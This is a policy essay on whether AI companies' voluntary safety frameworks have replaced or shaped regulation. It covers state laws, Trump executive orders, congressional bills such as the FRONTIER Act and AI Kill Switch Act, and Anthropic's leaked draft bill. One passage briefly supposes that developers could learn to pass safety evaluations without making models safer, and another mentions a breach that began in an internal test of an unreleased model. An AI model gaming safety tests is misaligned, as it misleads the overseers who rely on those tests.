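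The voluntary target may have postponed a law for ten years, but it also made the failure obvious because it was a number everyone could check. AI frameworks rarely contain one. The binding limit had its own weakness, because the official figures came from laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars on the road emitted 9% more than their official figures in 2001 and 42% more in 2015. Official emissions fell by about 50 grams over those years, but by that estimate real emissions fell by only about 15. Compulsory AI evaluations could have the same result if developers learn to do well on the tests without making their models safer.

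Self-regulation worked better in American nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the utilities created an institute to inspect their plants. Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the institute improved safety, partly because every utility knew that another company's accident could ruin them all. But the institute also had the backing of a federal regulator, and American AI companies have no equivalent regulator. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the regulator shut it down in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

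Wildeford's comparison with aviation is better evidence that an industry may want binding rules early than that voluntary standards have to come first. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, when American passenger airlines had barely begun, and aviation companies had lobbied for it because crashes frightened customers away. Wildeford also points out that aviation had decades to develop its standards, and that some risks leave no room for learning from failure. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam in Austin, Pennsylvania, collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people, but a large enough AI catastrophe might leave no one alive to pass a law.

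### What legislators copied

Carmakers and nuclear utilities knew that an authority would act if they failed. State legislatures have come closest to playing that role in American AI policy. California, New York and Illinois passed laws requiring the safety frameworks that companies had invented for themselves. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that the main House draft on AI appears to draw on all three states' laws.

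The 18 months that Anthropic had given governments to act ended in April 2026. By then California's law was in force and New York had finished amending its own, so Anthropic got much of the transparency it had asked for. But neither law did much to make companies write effective policies. As supporters had predicted, legislators copied the companies' frameworks, but they also left companies free to set their own standards.

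Europe is a less clear case. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the first scaling commitment, so the duty to control risk did not come from company policies. But the Code of Practice later adopted the idea of a safety framework.

Companies that had made commitments sometimes opposed binding versions of them. OpenAI opposed California's stricter bill in 2024 and argued that the federal government should handle the issue. In March 2025 it tried to replace regulation with voluntary measures by proposing to the White House that developers cooperate with federal officials in exchange for relief from state AI bills.

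### Federal orders since December 2025

In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject broad preemption of state AI laws, which would have overridden them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). President Trump then tried to restrain the states himself through an order he signed that December. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) justifies the order by the need for American "dominance" in AI.

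The order told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and to consider withholding some federal money from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order "can't block states". National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported in May that the Justice Department had set up a task force to bring lawsuits, but that the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled. New York and Illinois completed their laws after the order.

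Direct White House pressure worked better in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, which passed a state House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

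In May, concern about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model led the administration to consider going much further. National Law Review cites reports that companies might need government clearance before releasing certain models. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to how the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines.

The order Trump signed in June was much milder. It lets developers submit models for government testing before release but explicitly rules out compulsory approval, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Five leading developers had already agreed to such testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. The White House Accord, also voluntary, followed in September.

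This is the best evidence from AI policy that commitments can replace regulation. The administration considered a binding rule and chose a voluntary one, and the companies' existing cooperation made that choice easier to defend. But the administration had favoured light regulation all along, to promote growth and compete with China, so it might have made the same choice without any company commitments.

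Federal oversight has also been less voluntary than the orders suggest. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of advanced AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that lawmakers had not agreed on which core ideas to include in a law or whether federal rules should override state ones.

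| Proposal | What it would do | Position on state laws | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Require safety plans, incident reports and independent verification | Would bar new state duties on these subjects, but a revision would keep stricter state laws | Introduced in July, with revised text still unpublished in late November |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown | Its Democratic sponsor opposes treating federal standards as a ceiling | In committee in late November |
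| Senate draft | Create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models | Would override state AI laws | Under negotiation in September |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Ban superintelligence permanently | Not reported | Proposed |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have required licensed auditors to check large developers every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A single violation left uncorrected for 30 days could have cost a company $30 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million. In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models.

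Broadband Breakfast also reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze in a letter. At a debate in December, Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, answered that companies need one national standard and that conflicting state rules burden smaller businesses most. One of his examples was online age verification (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument is weaker for safety frameworks, because the three state laws cover nearly the same ground and apply mainly to large companies.

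In November Trahan outlined a version of the FRONTIER Act that would override only weaker state laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The scope of the override matters for scaling commitments because, if a federal law relied on company-written frameworks and also stopped states from demanding more, the companies' own standards could become the strictest rules in the country.

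The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, doesn't depend on a company's own thresholds. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have covered that breach, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others.

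The companies' promises do not seem to have reassured voters much. In a survey cited by Hendrix, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but they will need Republican support because their 56 senators fall short of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Some members of Congress are reluctant to back any AI law that doesn't limit the states. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give Washington strong powers and take some away from the states.

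### What the companies ask for

OpenAI's requests have changed considerably since it offered voluntary cooperation in 2025. On the day Trump issued the June order, the company published a blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, that called for a binding national framework, mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, independent audits and whistleblower protections.

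The Decoder suggests that OpenAI acted partly out of concern about safety and partly out of self-interest. Compulsory reviews would favour large, wealthy companies and could keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market. A binding rule would also constrain careless competitors, which no company can do alone, so a self-interested motive does not make the proposal wrong. But it is a reason to examine the details, such as how much testing would cost a smaller developer.

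In June, Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* went further. It compared advanced models to aircraft and proposed that the government be able to block models that fail safety tests. The tests would cover risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favouritism. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and the bill was considerably weaker than Amodei's proposal.

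| | Anthropic's position in June | Draft bill reported in October | Amodei's essay in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would test models? | A government agency or authorised private evaluators | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Government agencies or licensed evaluators |
| What could the government block? | Deployment of a model that poses an unacceptable risk | Release or use that poses an imminent danger of catastrophe, if a judge agrees | Release, training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk |
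| Could states go further? | Yes, unless Congress passed a strong law | Not on risk disclosure, outside evaluation or incident reporting | Yes, in most areas |

Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent danger of catastrophe, which the bill defines much as California's SB 53 does, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. AI companies could pay their evaluators directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

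thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, collects the reactions. Nathan Calvin thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law. He objected above all that it seemed to stop states from suspending dangerous models while making it very hard for the federal government to do so. Alex Bores, a lead sponsor of New York's law, said that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's own June framework and, in places, weaker than state laws already on the books.

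Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favourable, calling the draft "pretty reasonable". He credited Anthropic with proposing more than its rivals had, and preferred its rules on evaluators' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act. But he criticised the lack of government licensing for evaluators, because they might compete for business by offering the easiest audits.

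The draft also reversed the burden of proof in Amodei's comparison with aviation. A manufacturer has to show that a new aircraft is safe before it can carry passengers, whereas the draft would have made officials show that catastrophe was imminent. Even METR, with extensive access to Anthropic's data, could not say with confidence whether the company's models had crossed the automated-research threshold. A government department with less information would struggle to prove that catastrophe was imminent, which is much harder to establish.

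Anthropic had reason to want some protection from officials, since the administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend models in June. Bullock accepted that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit powers that a hostile president could abuse. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible way to do that, but the bill could have kept that requirement and still let the government act on a lower standard than imminent catastrophe.

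Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. He promised clearer wording on the states' role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said Anthropic had to consider members of Congress who would not support a bill without preemption. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi found this reply better than a full defence of the draft but thought the federal standard was still too weak to justify overriding state law.

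Amodei later conceded to Calvin that the draft was one of the things that could have been handled better. According to thezvi's summary, he took responsibility but did not accept that a company should expect to make no mistakes.

Amodei's November essay moved closer to the critics' position. It said a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", as thezvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for harm, and that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The critics had shown that outsiders can influence a company's position once they know what it is asking for. But Anthropic had shown its weaker proposal to Congress in private, and the public learned of it only through a leak. Anthropic has not yet published a bill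 based on the November principles.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei's new principles would let regulators stop the training or internal use of a dangerous model, as well as its release. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and no company could exceed them without matching improvements in safety. This would turn the central promise of the early scaling commitments into law and let someone other than the company judge whether it had kept that promise. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, considers the proposal too weak, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

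Amodei now wants much of what Wasil wanted in 2023, including an agency that can prohibit a model. He explains the delay by saying nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so an early law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Wasil's licensing agency could have avoided part of that problem by requiring companies to show that their models were safe. But as Wasil argued at the time, reliable tests did not exist, so the agency would have had to approve models on poor evidence or block them all. Amodei acknowledged in June that the policy response was at least a year behind the technology.
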